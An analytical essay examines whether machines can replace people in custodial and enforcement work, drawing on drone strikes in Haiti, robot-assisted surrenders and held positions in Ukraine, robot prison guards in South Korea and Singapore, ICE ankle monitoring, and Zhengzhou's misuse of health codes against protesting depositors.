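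Port-au-Prince and its suburbs have nearly three million people. Even if all 2,500 Salvadorans stayed there, they would add fewer than one enforcer per 1,000 inhabitants, and some of them would be off duty or guarding their own base. They could probably hold a few important sites, but Haiti would need many more police of its own to hold every recaptured neighbourhood. A class of 1,192 new officers graduated in May.

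### Arrested or killed

The Gang Suppression Force arrested 40 suspected gang members in Sarthe, near the main airport, on 2 December, according to ABC News' *Forces snatch critical territory back from Haitian gangs as many celebrate* (2026). It handed a child over to Haiti's child protection authorities. This was custodial work, and it included recognising that the child needed different treatment. In Martissant, by contrast, the police announced 34 deaths, and the Associated Press mentioned no arrests.

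Having people on the scene makes arrests possible but doesn't ensure them. Reuters' *UN says kidnappings in Haiti's capital rose in third quarter* (2026) reports that the UN documented 44 executions or attempted executions by police officers between July and September, up from 14 in the previous three months. Some officers evidently chose to kill suspects they could have arrested.

Haiti also has almost nowhere to put more prisoners. At the end of June its prisons held 7,563 people, or 313 per cent of their capacity of about 2,400. Each prisoner had less than a third of a square metre, and 82 per cent were awaiting trial. Forty-nine died in the first half of the year. Retaking the penitentiary may help once it is usable, but it will need guards. Until then, anyone arrested goes to a prison that can barely keep him alive, and the government has an incentive to kill suspects instead.

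### Did the drones make the advance possible?

Drones alone did not take or hold territory. By March 2026, after nearly a year of supporting strikes, security forces had not fully retaken any gang territory. Where gangs withdrew, police had usually gone in. Gangs returned to Bel-Air and La Saline even though drone operations continued.

The drones may still have weakened the gangs enough for police and soldiers to advance. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime judged the drones' tactical effect significant because gang leaders had to keep moving and found it harder to mount attacks in daylight. In Bel-Air, police went door to door in early 2026 with direct drone support. Security operations across Haiti killed or injured roughly 1,650 people in the first quarter of 2026, while only one police officer died and nine were injured. If most of the casualties were armed gang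 members, drones and helicopters probably spared the police a great deal of close fighting, but the low police losses would be less impressive if many of the casualties were unarmed.

The Panel attributes the gains downtown partly to fighting within Viv Ansanm, which had weakened the gang in Bel-Air, and also to new police equipment and better coordination. Then, in the autumn, 2,500 foreign soldiers arrived. By the time of the offensive, the drones had been flying for about twenty months, but the Salvadorans had been there for only weeks. The timing suggests that a lack of soldiers had held the government back, although the soldiers might have made less progress if the gangs had never been bombed.

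The two explanations are compatible, since drones can be useless for holding a street and still help ground forces reach it. To measure the drones' contribution, researchers would need to compare districts that had received many strikes before the ground forces came with similar districts that had received few. They would also need to know how many gunmen each gang had, how long it resisted and how many police or soldiers it killed.

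Martissant and Carrefour allow a rough version of this comparison. Drones had struck Martissant repeatedly, but fighting was still going on there two weeks after police entered. Carrefour was not among the nine municipalities that the UN human rights office listed as the main areas of drone and helicopter operations up to January 2026, and gang leaders had felt safer there. Yet the Salvadorans secured two sites in Carrefour within about a day. This is weak evidence against the idea that strikes had to come first, because the two sites were easier to secure than a whole district, the soldiers had helicopters, and drones may have attacked Carrefour after January.

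Events after the offensive could provide better evidence about holding ground. If gangs stay out of districts that have police posts but few drone flights, and return to districts with frequent flights but no posts, the police are holding the ground. If gangs stay out of both kinds of district, drones are more useful for control than the record up to September suggests. The evidence so far shows clearly that drones could not hold ground alone. They plausibly helped the advance, but that help has not been measured.

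### Gangs and unarmed citizens

A gang that rules a district needs armed men at its checkpoints and strongholds, and a drone operator can sometimes see them. An operator looking for the organiser of a labour strike has much less visible evidence. Even gang members have become harder to recognise, and the Gang Suppression Force says some now dress as women to avoid capture.

Killing a gang's gunmen weakens its hold on a road, and the government only needs them to stop. A ruler facing a general strike, by contrast, needs the strikers back at work.

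Gang members may also have little chance to obey. A drone cannot accept a surrender, so a man who puts down his rifle but stays in his neighbourhood may still be hit. He then has little reason to put it down, according to the deterrence condition. Some members were also forced to join, including at least 32 boys aged 14 to 16 who died in fighting with the security forces in Gressier in August 2026.

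Unarmed people can often obey by staying indoors, and in Haiti some did so without any order. Residents told Human Rights Watch that the drones made them afraid to leave their homes. For Haiti's government this was a harmful side effect, but a ruler who wanted to keep protesters off the streets might welcome it. Drones could therefore be better at clearing unarmed people from a square than at driving a gang from its stronghold, at least as long as people could afford to stay at home.

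Unarmed people also put up less resistance on the ground. Gangs with rifles kept police out of parts of Port-au-Prince for years, whereas Punjab's police could walk into the farmers' camps and put people on buses. A regime facing unarmed citizens would need drones less to clear the way for its police.

The fighting in Haiti is also weak evidence of whether enforcers would refuse to attack their own people. Gangs had killed police officers and terrorised their neighbours, and many Haitians cheered the offensive. In one video of helicopters firing on Carrefour, a man laughs and shouts with joy. Police and drone operators would probably find it much harder to attack a peaceful crowd. A government could hire foreign contractors to fly the drones, as Haiti may already have done, but it would need far more people to guard captured areas than to fly the drones.

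## Robots that took positions and prisoners in Ukraine

The strongest evidence that machines can do custodial work comes from the war in Ukraine, where Russian soldiers have surrendered to robots. In the summer of 2025, Ukraine's Third Assault Brigade took prisoners from a fortified position before any of its infantry entered it. The brigade also says that one armed robot held a road junction for about 45 days that summer. Haiti's drones had not taken prisoners or held ground.

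The robots are mostly small tracked or wheeled vehicles that carry supplies, explosives or a machine gun. A soldier usually steers each one by video from several kilometres away, so most of these cases involve remote control rather than autonomy.

### The surrender in Kharkiv region

The position was a dugout in a tree line in Kharkiv region, in north-eastern Ukraine. Neighbouring units had attacked it twice and failed. On 9 July 2025 the brigade announced that it had taken the position using only drones and ground robots. The brigade did not say when the operation took place (Fratsyvir, 2025, *In historic feat, Ukraine's 3rd Brigade captures Russian troops*).

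The brigade's operators described what happened in a recorded interview quoted in Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots*. They first hit the entrance of the dugout with an explosive drone and a ground robot carrying three anti-tank mines. The blast did not fully destroy the dugout, so they were ordered to strike again. As the next robot approached, two surviving soldiers put out a piece of cardboard on which they had written, in Russian, that they wanted to surrender. One operator said the Russians had realised "we were going to blow it up again".

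An officer then lowered a small camera drone towards the two men and beckoned them with it. They followed it to a chosen spot and lay down. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Ground Drones Storm Russian Position, Take Prisoners in Battlefield First* (2025) reports that drones guided them to the Ukrainian lines, where soldiers took them into custody.

Ukrainian infantry, who had been waiting to clear the area after the strikes, occupied the whole treeline in 15 minutes without firing a shot. The brigade called this an assault by unmanned platforms alone. Unmanned platforms did all the fighting, but people received the prisoners and occupied the treeline.

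Almost everything known about the operation comes from the brigade, which recruits heavily and had just opened a school for robot operators, so it had reasons to advertise. Its video shows the explosion, the sign and the men lying on the ground, which leaves little doubt that somebody surrendered. The number of prisoners is less certain. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A drone lab on the front lines* describes what seems to be the same event, but in its version a robot fired a rocket and broadcast "Surrender or die", and seventeen Russians came out with their hands up.

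Two prisoners is a much more likely count than seventeen. The brigade itself reported two, and it had no reason to understate its success. The deputy commander of NC13, the unit that carried out the operation, later told Reuters that at least two prisoners had surrendered to its robots, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*. He is unlikely to have described it that way if seventeen had surrendered in a single day.

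### What the prisoners did themselves

The table sets out who or what did each part of the capture.

| Part of the capture | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Approaching the men | A ground robot loaded with explosives |
| Reading their intentions | Operators watching through a drone's camera |
| Getting them out of the dugout | The men's fear of another explosion |
| Moving them | The men walked, following a drone |
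| Restraining them | The men lay down |
| Searching and guarding them | Soldiers |

The brigade has not described the search of the prisoners. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ground robots of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade force Russian troops to surrender* (2025) mentions only that the men became prisoners in accordance with protocol, which would normally include a search.

The machines threatened the prisoners and showed them where to go, but the prisoners did most of the physical work that officers do in an arrest. They left the dugout, crossed open ground and lay down where soldiers could approach them safely. The Iraqi sheikhs at Samawah had also turned themselves in. The pilots there could not take back a bomb once they had dropped it, but a robot can wait, so its operator can stop an attack after seeing a cardboard sign.

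The deterrence condition explains why the threat worked so well. The two men would almost certainly die if they stayed and would probably live if they came out. Schelling pointed out that a threat also has to include a believable promise, and Ukraine had spent years making this one believable. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* describes the "I Want to Live" programme, through which Russian soldiers could text to arrange a time to surrender and then follow a drone out with their hands up. Ukraine also benefits from keeping its promise because it can exchange prisoners for its own captured soldiers.

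Haiti's gang members have no comparable promise, and the drones there kill men who might have surrendered. The difference lies mainly with the operators, who can use a drone to accept a surrender if they want prisoners and have soldiers nearby to receive them.

Ukraine has used robots to take prisoners more than once. In January 2026 three Russians surrendered near Lyman, in Donetsk region, to a remotely operated robot with a machine gun. Litnarovych's *This Ukrainian AI Robot Just Captured Three Russian Soldiers* quotes the announcement by the robot's maker, DevDroid, which said "The exchange fund has been replenished," meaning the prisoners Ukraine holds for exchange. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said more than 100 Russians surrendered that winter because of unmanned systems, which include flying drones, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank.

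Fedorov did not say how many Russians had the chance to surrender to a machine but stayed where they were. Armies publish videos of surrenders, while a man who stays in his dugout may only be counted among the dead. A hundred surrenders could therefore mean that most of the soldiers who had the chance took it, or that only a small fraction did.

### If a soldier does not come out

If the two men had refused to leave the dugout, the operators could have blown it up or left them there. The operator of a robot with a machine gun can also fire a warning burst, but the robot can't go down into a dugout and pull somebody out. Khartiia, a brigade of Ukraine's National Guard, took a position north of Kharkiv with about 50 aerial drones and an unknown number of ground robots. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by 404 Media, the brigade's spokesperson said that the people who went in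 afterwards to secure the position found Russian corpses. The newspaper did not mention any surrenders.

The laws of war allow operators to kill an enemy soldier who has not surrendered, even if he is only sitting in a dugout. Police may not kill a suspect just for refusing to leave his flat. A government that ignored this limit could send a robot to threaten him with death, but if he refused and the robot killed him, the government would have no prisoner to question or put on trial.

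A wounded man may want to surrender but be unable to hold up a sign or follow a drone, and an operator may not be able to tell whether he is reaching for a weapon or a bandage. Ukrainian robots transport wounded people, but the known cases involve Ukraine's own soldiers. *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) describes a robot that travelled about 12 kilometres each way near Pokrovsk in March 2026 to fetch a casualty. The journey took 12 hours, and the soldier survived even though a drone hit the robot. Another soldier was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Ukraine lost six robots trying to reach him before the seventh brought him back.

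A robot could carry a wounded prisoner in the same way if he could climb aboard; otherwise, someone would have to lift him. In either case, someone would have to search him and treat his wounds.

A soldier may also doubt the threat or the promise. After the first explosions, the men in the dugout had little reason to doubt the threat. The promise is harder to prove from a distance, particularly to someone who has heard that the enemy mistreats prisoners. He may also be more afraid of his own side. Delyurman (2026), in *Inside Operation Vivaldi*, spent time in August 2026 with Ukrainian drone operators as they helped bombard a Russian howitzer. They said its crew would not abandon it because they feared their own commanders more. The operators were partly guessing, but the deterrence condition covers such cases. If a man expects his own side to shoot him for giving up, obeying the robot is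 as dangerous as defying it, so its threat gives him no reason to come out.

### Taking a position

Khartiia carried out the first known Ukrainian assault without infantry near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, in December 2024. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment* (2024) recorded it as the first reported attack that used only ground robots and FPV drones, which a pilot flies through an onboard camera. The Kyiv Independent's *Inside Ukraine's historic first all-drone assault on Russian positions* (2025) reports that Khartiia launched about 30 drones and ground robots, each with its own pilot, and that fewer than 100 people took part, including planners and supply staff. They rehearsed three times, and the attack lasted an hour or two.

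So the assault took roughly three people for every machine, though it kept them out of danger. Infantry moved in as soon as the robots had finished, and Ukrainian troops still held the position in February 2025. The corpses that Khartiia's spokesperson mentioned may date from this attack, because the brigade, month and area are the same, although 404 Media places that operation a year later.

On 13 April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that unmanned platforms alone had taken an enemy position "for the first time in the history of this war", and that the Russians there had surrendered. His speech, President of Ukraine's *Every New Ukrainian Development Shortens the Distance to Peace* (2026), gives no place or date for the operation. The Third Assault Brigade had made the same claim nine months earlier, so he may have been describing its operation or a later one. In The Moscow Times'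 *Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With Drones and Robots* (2026), Ivan Stupak, a former officer of Ukraine's security service, guessed that the position was small and of secondary importance, but said the next one could be larger.

Zelensky added that ground robots had carried out more than 22,000 missions in three months. Few of these can have been assaults, since robots completed 24,543 supply and evacuation missions between January and March, according to Defence Ministry figures in Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026).

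### Forty-five days at a junction

The best evidence that a robot can hold a position day after day comes from the summer of 2025, when the Third Assault Brigade replaced an infantry post with the Droid TW 12.7, a tracked robot with a heavy machine gun. Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026) quotes a military spokesperson who said the robot defended a "key intersection" for 45 days and stopped every attempt to break through. Its operator was about 10 kilometres away.

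Like the account of the July surrender, this story comes from people with an interest in it. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat robot equipped with Browning 12.7 mm heavy machine gun* reports that NC13's commander, Mykola Zinkevych, told the story in an interview with DevDroid, which also makes this robot.

Zinkevych later told Business Insider that the robot was alone at the position because "robots don't bleed". Charter97 (2026), a Belarusian news site that relayed the interview, reports that the robot moved between positions at the command post's request. A crew about 4 kilometres from the front line serviced it every two days. Each service took about four hours at first, and about two after the unit bought extra batteries. If the robot was out of action during servicing, it was unavailable for 4 to 8 per cent of the time, plus any travel time.

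Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026) explains that the robot also depended on drones, which watched the area continuously and passed targets to its operator. The post still needed that operator, a service crew and people to run the drones. An infantry post also needs supplies and support, so the robot may have saved some labour, but its clearest benefit was that no Ukrainian had to hold the junction under fire.

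### The dispute over replacing infantry

General Andrii Biletskyi commands the Third Army Corps, which includes the Third Assault Brigade. In March 2026 he told Militarnyi that robots could replace up to a third of the infantry on the line of contact (Kohanets, *Ground Robots Could Replace One-Third of Troops*). The Lowy Institute reports that he forecast a cut of up to 30 per cent in frontline infantry by the end of 2026, and possibly 80 per cent later.

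RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), published a week after Zelensky's speech, predicts that robots will mainly support soldiers for the foreseeable future. Soldiers can climb, jump and wade across ground that stops wheels and tracks. Most robots also need a constant link to an operator. The enemy can jam a radio link, and a blast can cut a cable. A self-driving robot would not need the link, but RAND judges that autonomy is still mostly limited to narrow tasks such as highlighting enemy positions. It adds that remote operation does not drastically reduce the number of people an army needs.

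The two forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because much of an infantryman's work is support, such as carrying ammunition and water to the front and bringing the wounded back. If robots do the carrying, fewer soldiers have to be at the front, even if robots never win a firefight.

Results since the summer fit this reading. Supply and evacuation missions rose from 7,511 in January to 25,143 in August. Bidochko reports that these made up about 95 per cent of robot tasks in the Third Assault Brigade, and combat 2 per cent. 24 Канал's *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов* (2026) reports that during Operation Vivaldi, the corps's counter-offensive near Lyman, robots did up to 80 per cent of the supply work and 90 per cent of the evacuation of wounded soldiers. The outlet says the robots replaced about 6,000 infantrymen. That would be a large step towards Biletskyi's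 target, but it is unclear how anyone arrived at the number, or how many infantry the corps would have used without robots.

Operation Vivaldi, in which Ukraine gained ground against a larger army, also tested whether robots could lead an advance. The corps says it regained 277 square kilometres and 16 settlements, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* (2026). Axe (2026), in *Ukraine Counterattacked Under A Blanket Of Air Power*, puts the gain at only about 34 square miles, or 88 square kilometres.

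The Cipher Brief's *How Ukraine’s Ground Robots Are Changing the Battlefield* (2026) describes robots in this operation getting behind Russian lines and disrupting the defences. This goes somewhat beyond the supporting role that RAND expected, but the robots did it to clear the way for infantry. Delyurman watched live footage of two Ukrainian soldiers running through the ruins of apartment buildings and disappearing into a basement.

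Robots can replace soldiers more fully in a raid than in seizing and holding ground, because nobody has to stay afterwards. In August 2024, Ukrainian commandos landed on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit, fought and withdrew. Bidochko reports that in July 2026 an unmanned boat landed a ground robot there to attack Russian targets.

A much larger attack without infantry failed. In early November 2026, news emerged that Ukraine had sent 28 armed robots against Russian positions near Lyman. Russian sources said their drones had stopped the advance. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, agrees but argues that the defeat hardly matters, since Ukraine is producing tens of thousands of ground robots and a later attack may succeed. No Ukrainian infantry died in the attack, which makes it easier for Ukraine to try again.

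RAND's point about autonomy has become outdated fastest. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*, reports that a robot drove itself almost 20 kilometres along a route that troops had already scanned, which left its crew free to watch for mines and Russian drones. Katola (2026), in *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*, describes a longer mission by robots made by Tencore. If crews no longer have to steer, each crew could eventually run several robots, which would also weaken RAND's point about personnel. Unlike driving a supply route, however, accepting a surrender involves judging people.

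A Ukrainian officer cited by the Lowy Institute said that in some conditions, rough ground and Russian drones stop robots from reaching their destination four times out of five. Reuters found that robots can't clear a building or a trench as an infantry team can. The Defence Ministry seems to be planning for these limits. In April 2026, it announced new "drone assault units" that combine aerial drones and ground robots with infantry, the Milwaukee Independent reports.

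Two incidents in towns show the difference people make inside buildings. In Kupiansk, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukrainian troops rescue civilians using ground drone* (2026), Ukrainian forces used robots against Russian soldiers who had occupied a house, and killed them. In Lyman, according to Militarnyi's *Battalion Commander of the 63rd Brigade, Along With Deputy Chief of Staff*, a battalion commander and two other Ukrainian officers searched the buildings themselves and captured three Russians who had slipped into the town. The Third Army Corps, which has done more than most to develop ground robots, announced this capture too.

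### A treeline and an inhabited street

At the front, an operator guarding a treeline can usually assume that anyone approaching from the Russian side is an enemy soldier, so he doesn't need to know the person's name or what they have done. People only have to stay away to obey him, and he can see on his screen whether they do. A machine gun and a camera are therefore enough to hold the position, as long as the link works and someone changes the batteries.

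People who live on a street can't obey by staying away from it, because they have to go out to buy bread, visit relatives and get to work. A resident carrying a bag of potatoes may look just like one carrying grenades, so someone has to stop people, search their bags and let most of them go. If the operator shot everyone who came outside, obedient residents would be in as much danger as rebels.

Even close to the front, soldiers meet people they should not shoot. In May 2026, four elderly people in a town near Lyman asked for help at a Third Army Corps position, and ground robots carried them out of the combat zone. The robots made the dangerous trip, but first somebody had to hear the request and decide that these people were not a threat.

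Residents could also get much closer to a robot than Russian soldiers could at the junction. They could throw a sheet over its camera, as the man in Lubbock did, or tip it into a ditch. Two police officers can push a teenager away from their car, but the operator of an armed robot might have to choose between shooting him and losing the machine. The service crew would also have to come through the same neighbourhood every two days.

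A government could make a street more like a treeline by ordering everyone indoors and having robots fire at anyone who came out. Enforcing this might take very few people for a night or two, and it would be a terrifying use of existing machines. But the residents would soon run out of food, and the government would want them back at work. It would then have to let some people through and stop others, which the robot at the junction never had to do.

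## Confinement by locks, ankle tags and phone permits

The main objection to the claim that custody needs human hands is that a machine that cannot handcuff a struggling man can still lock him in. Arrests are hard for robots partly because they happen in streets and flats that nobody designed for arrests, whereas a government can design a prison so that holding people takes very little dexterity. It can also confine people without a prison by using ankle tags, or use their phones to keep them off trains and out of shops.

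Ordinary prisons already show this to some extent, since a wall can hold a prisoner all night without anyone having to judge how much force to use to restrain him.

### Robot guards in Pohang and Singapore

South Korea tested robot guards at a prison in Pohang in 2012. The Los Angeles Times' *South Korean robot prison guards* (2011) reported beforehand that the project would cost $864,000 and the trial would last a month. The three robots were each 1.5 metres tall and had four wheels, according to the Law Gazette. They were to patrol the corridors at night and scan the cells for suspicious behaviour and injured prisoners. A professor involved in the project said their job was "not cracking down on violent prisoners".

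*Robot guards being tested in South Korea* (Yirka, 2012) was written while the trial was under way. The robots moved by themselves within set areas and alerted human guards, who then dealt with the problem, so even a complete success would have shown only that a robot can call for a guard. The results do not seem to have been widely reported, and it is unclear whether the robots noticed anything that guards would have missed.

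Singapore has gone much further. In 2017 its prison service launched a strategy called Prisons Without Guards. *Technology Implementation Case*, a Justice Trends article by one of the service's officials, describes it in detail. Soh Wai Wah, then commissioner of prisons, says in GovInsider's *Singapore wants a prison without guards* that he chose a "provocative" vision to show what technology could do and that, despite the name, he had no plan to cut staff. Officers would spend less time on patrol and more on rehabilitation.

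Singapore still employs many prison officers. Its prisons held 8,886 people at the end of 2025, according to the Singapore Prison Service's *SPS and YRSG Annual Statistics Release for 2025*. The Ministry of Finance's *FY2025 Expenditure Estimates* provides for 1,954 uniformed prison posts, or 220 per 1,000 prisoners. The same budget provides for 14,185 uniformed police posts for a population of about 6.1 million, or 2.3 per 1,000 people. Holding people in prison therefore takes about 95 times as many officers as policing the same number of people outside. The comparison is rough because some prison officers work at headquarters or supervise offenders in the community, and the police also use national servicemen.

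Since officers work in shifts, perhaps one is on duty for every 20 prisoners. Walls, locks and cameras make that possible. It is harder to tell whether the newer technology has reduced the number of officers needed. The official ratio of prisoners to staff, which counts everyone who works inside the prisons, fell from 7.6 in 2010 to 5.9 in 2015, before the strategy began. Between 2023 and 2025 the number of prisoners rose by 11 per cent and the number of uniformed posts by only 2 per cent. Cameras may have made officers more productive, or Singapore, with its shrinking workforce, may have been unable to recruit more.

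The cameras cost S$96.5 million and cover all the areas that prisoners use. In two prisons, software also analyses the footage for violent movements and alerts officers, who check whether a fight has broken out. Nobody escaped in 2025, but assaults rose from 54.4 to 76.7 per 10,000 inmates despite the constant surveillance. The prison service attributes the rise to larger numbers of young and remand prisoners, and the cameras may also have recorded assaults that officers would once have missed.

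In October 2026 Singapore began a three-month trial of a 510-kilogram robot that can intervene in fights. Three prisons were to receive one each. In *Robots to be deployed to stop fights in Singapore prisons*, Mujibah (2026) describes watching a demonstration in which the robot drove through a plastic chair and sprayed water at two officers playing brawling inmates. In a real fight it would use pepper spray for about 20 seconds, until officers arrived.

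The robot patrols by itself but cannot yet recognise a fight and act on it. An officer in a control room sends it to the scene, speaks through it and decides whether to use the spray, a bright light or a very loud sound (Singapore Prison Service, 2026). All three are means of dispersal, used here inside a prison. Spray can make two men let go of each other, but it also hits the victim, who may be pinned down and unable to obey a warning to move.

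Singapore also wants humanoid robots to work alongside its police, prison and civil defence officers by 2028. Sun (2026), in *AI humanoid robots to be deployed with Home Team officers by 2028*, reports that the government has committed S$100 million to a centre that will develop them. The robots would examine the scene after an explosion for the police, and search cells and check the yard in prisons. Edwin Tong, a home affairs minister, said the aim was to support officers rather than replace them.

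The date has already slipped by about a year. The Star's *Singapore's Home Team humanoid robots to be deployed by mid-2027* (2025) gave the earlier target, though for firefighting, rescue and work with hazardous materials rather than prisons. According to InternetUA's *Небезпечні завдання* (2026), the developers still plan to improve the robots' hands, finger precision and sense of touch for cell searches. Given how fast robots improved in 2026, 2028 seems plausible for searching an empty cell, though somebody would first have to get the prisoner out.

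### What prison staff still do

The table compares what machines do in Singapore's prisons, or may do soon, with what is left for the staff.

| Task | Machines | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Medical care | Video consultations with hospital doctors; software that looks for signs of self-harm | Give medicine, revive people, lift and wash the frail |
| Searches | Humanoids may search cells by 2028 | Search clothing and bodies |
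| Moving prisoners | Cameras may let cooperative prisoners walk through the building unescorted | Restrain or carry those who refuse |
| Fights and riots | Raise the alarm, film, warn and spray | Separate people, treat the injured, retake a wing |

The medical work is growing as inmates age. CNA's *Singapore prisons adapt as inmate population ages* (2026) reports that about one in six of Singapore's inmates was 60 or older in 2025, up from one in ten in 2019. A riot is the hardest case for a robot, because prisoners can attack it together. The Law Gazette's columnist recalls an American robot guard that went into action only once, to film a prison riot, and calls that deployment "a one-way mission".

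Hong Kong's experience also suggests that automation leaves prison staff with plenty of work. In May 2021 the city reopened a minimum-security institution as its first "smart prison", where it planned to hold people resisting removal from the territory. *CE launches HK's first smart prison* (2021) mentions a patrol robot and a robotic dog still in development. A year later, according to the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ13*, the prison service was still recruiting junior officers all year round, with new ones starting every month. But only one of its 29 institutions had been fully converted, so this is weak evidence of what would happen if all of them were.

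A government could redesign prisons more radically, giving each cell a toilet, a shower and a hatch for food so that prisoners would hardly ever have to leave. Video links can already replace trips to hospital, and Singapore's budget includes a S$20.8 million project that involves a video court. Confining people this way would be cruel, because long isolation damages them, but it would eliminate most escorts and many fights.

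Such a prison would still need staff to enter cells in emergencies, for example to treat a man who has cut his wrists, unless the government did not care whether he lived. This exception weakens the claim that custody needs many staff, because much of their work comes from the duty of care. Haiti's overcrowded prisons show that a state can badly neglect that duty and still keep thousands of people locked up.

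However cruel a prison is, officers still have to arrest people, bring them there and put them in cells. A better lock doesn't make that work easier.

### Tagging immigrants in the United States

The United States uses electronic monitoring instead of detention for some immigrants whose cases are still open or whom it has not yet deported. On 7 February 2026, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was monitoring 179,991 people and holding 68,289 in detention, according to *ICE Immigration Detention* (2026) by TRAC, a research group that collects government data. TRAC has warned that ICE's monitoring figures may contain errors. Morrissey (2025), in *ICE Is Putting Ankle Monitors on People Who Show Up*, reports that by August 2025 people had spent an average of more than 700 days in the monitoring programme.

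Some people in the programme wear a GPS tag on the ankle or wrist. Others report in through a phone app that checks their face, voice and location (Documented, 2025). A few call a dedicated number, and software compares their voice with a recording, according to Hankinson's (2025) testimony to Congress.

The app once allowed ICE to monitor even more people. The number peaked at about 375,000 in late 2022, when use of the app was at its highest, according to Kocher's *Trump Administration Orders Massive Expansion of GPS Ankle Monitors for Immigrants*. In June 2025 ICE told its staff to put ankle tags on everyone in the programme "whenever possible", as The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in *ICE moves to shackle some 180,000 immigrants with GPS ankle monitors* (2025). Scripps News quoted the chief executive of the GEO Group as saying that the number of people on ankle tags rose from 17,000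 in 2025 to 54,000 in 2026. GEO owns BI Incorporated, which runs the monitoring, and is also the largest private operator of ICE detention centres.

Monitoring is much cheaper than detention. A few years ago, ICE put the cost at less than $4.20 a day for monitoring and about $152 for detention. More recently, Scripps News reported that ICE had committed $228.5 million under a contract BI won in September 2025. If that covers about a year, it comes to roughly $3.50 per person per day, close to ICE's earlier figure for monitoring. The estimate is crude because the sum leaves out ICE's own officers and may cover a different period. GEO's chief executive says ankle tags cost far more than the app, so the new policy has probably made the programme more expensive.

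Monitoring also needs far fewer people than detention, though the exact number is hard to establish because BI's employees do much of the supervision. At Singapore's ratio, guarding 180,000 prisoners would take almost 40,000 uniformed officers. Monitoring the same number of people would take 1,800 caseworkers if each supervised 100, a caseload assumed only for illustration.

Most people in the programme turn up in court. ICE told members of Congress that in the 2024 financial year, participants whose court dates it tracked attended 98.6 per cent of all hearings but only 90.4 per cent of final hearings. The deterrence condition helps to explain the difference. An early hearing takes a morning, while a final hearing may end in an order to leave the country, so participants have much more to lose by attending.

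These figures measure missed hearings, which is not quite the same as absconding. Someone can attend every hearing and disappear after losing the case. The figures also do not show how much the monitoring achieved, because many people would have gone to court without it, especially those with a good claim to asylum.

Singapore's figures also suggest that compliance depends heavily on who is being supervised. In 2025, 96.3 per cent of ordinary prisoners in community programmes completed them, compared with 64.5 per cent of those from drug rehabilitation centres. The drug users' programmes can involve urine tests as well as tags, so many of the failures probably had nothing to do with running away.

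### When someone cuts the tag

An ankle tag can signal that its wearer has cut the strap, and where, but it can't physically restrain anyone. The monitoring company can pass the alert to ICE. An officer then has to decide whether to pursue the case and, if so, find and arrest the person. The same applies if someone lets the battery run down or stops answering the app. Wearers charge their own tags, so the system depends on their cooperation every day.

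They help because they expect to be arrested if they don't. That threat is credible to each person separately, but it works only while few people defy the system at the same time, because ICE could not arrest everyone at once. If a tenth of the 180,000 disappeared in one week, catching all 18,000 would take 144,000 officer-hours, or 18 working days for 1,000 officers. This assumes two officers and four hours for each arrest, the figure used earlier for people identified on film. Finding people who are hiding would take much longer, and ICE would then need somewhere to hold them.

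ICE may also be weakening the reason to obey by arresting people who report as required. Sahan Journal reports that Yolanda, a mother of three in Minnesota, had followed the programme's rules for nearly ten years. For six of them she answered a weekly phone call and memorised a four-digit code. In February 2026 ICE arrested her at an in-person check-in, then released her with an ankle tag. Such arrests raise *q* in the deterrence condition, the risk to people who obey. An immigrant who hears about Yolanda may decide that the next check-in is more dangerous than staying away.

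On the other hand, check-ins make arrests much easier. Yolanda came in herself, like the sheikhs who came in to surrender at Samawah, so officers did not have to search for her. A government can exploit this compliance for a while, but each arrest gives others a reason to stop complying.

### Red codes in Zhengzhou

In June 2022 officials in Zhengzhou, the capital of China's Henan province, used a public health system to stop a protest. Four rural banks in the province had frozen withdrawals in April. Hundreds of depositors travelled to Zhengzhou over the following months to demand their money, and some planned to gather there on 13 June.

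During the pandemic, everyone in China needed a health code on their phone. People had to scan a code at every public place they visited, which brought up their own health code (Fortune, 2022). A green code let them in, while a red one, meant for people at high risk of carrying Covid, kept them out of public places and off public transport. Many depositors' codes turned red on the day of the planned protest.

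The officials had not checked whether these people were ill, or even whether they were in town. One woman's code turned red at home in Luohe, another city in Henan, after she scanned a code from Zhengzhou, according to Global Times. Another depositor had scanned a code shared in a chat group, which was for an exit of Zhengzhou's railway station. In total, 1,317 depositors received red codes, and Sixth Tone reports that only 446 of them were in Zhengzhou.

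Five people were enough to change the health codes. China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* reports that Feng Xianbin and Zhang Linlin, who ran the social control department of the city's epidemic headquarters, made the decision. They passed it to Zhao Yong and Chen Chong, two officials responsible for public order and health codes, and to Yang Yaohuan, the deputy manager of a local data company. Global Times' *5 officials in C China's Henan punished for abusing the health code* confirms that these three had the codes changed. Neither newspaper mentions that any of the five objected.

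The Zhengzhou authorities announced on 22 June that they had punished all five officials, Caixin's *Local Officials Punished for Abusing China's Health Code System* (2022) reported. Feng Xianbin, the most senior, lost his party posts, and the others received lighter penalties. According to the official statement, quoted by Asia Financial, he and Zhang had acted "without authorisation". Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga* adds that legal experts still found it unclear who was liable for invading the depositors' privacy.

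Some depositors' codes turned red again in early July despite the punishments, according to Feng Hao (2022), in *Health Codes of Depositors at Henan’s Rural Banks Mysteriously Turn Red Again*. The protests also continued, and on 10 July a large crowd of depositors gathered outside the central bank's branch in Zhengzhou. Widely shared videos showed uniformed police standing by while men in white shirts dragged protesters away and beat some of them.

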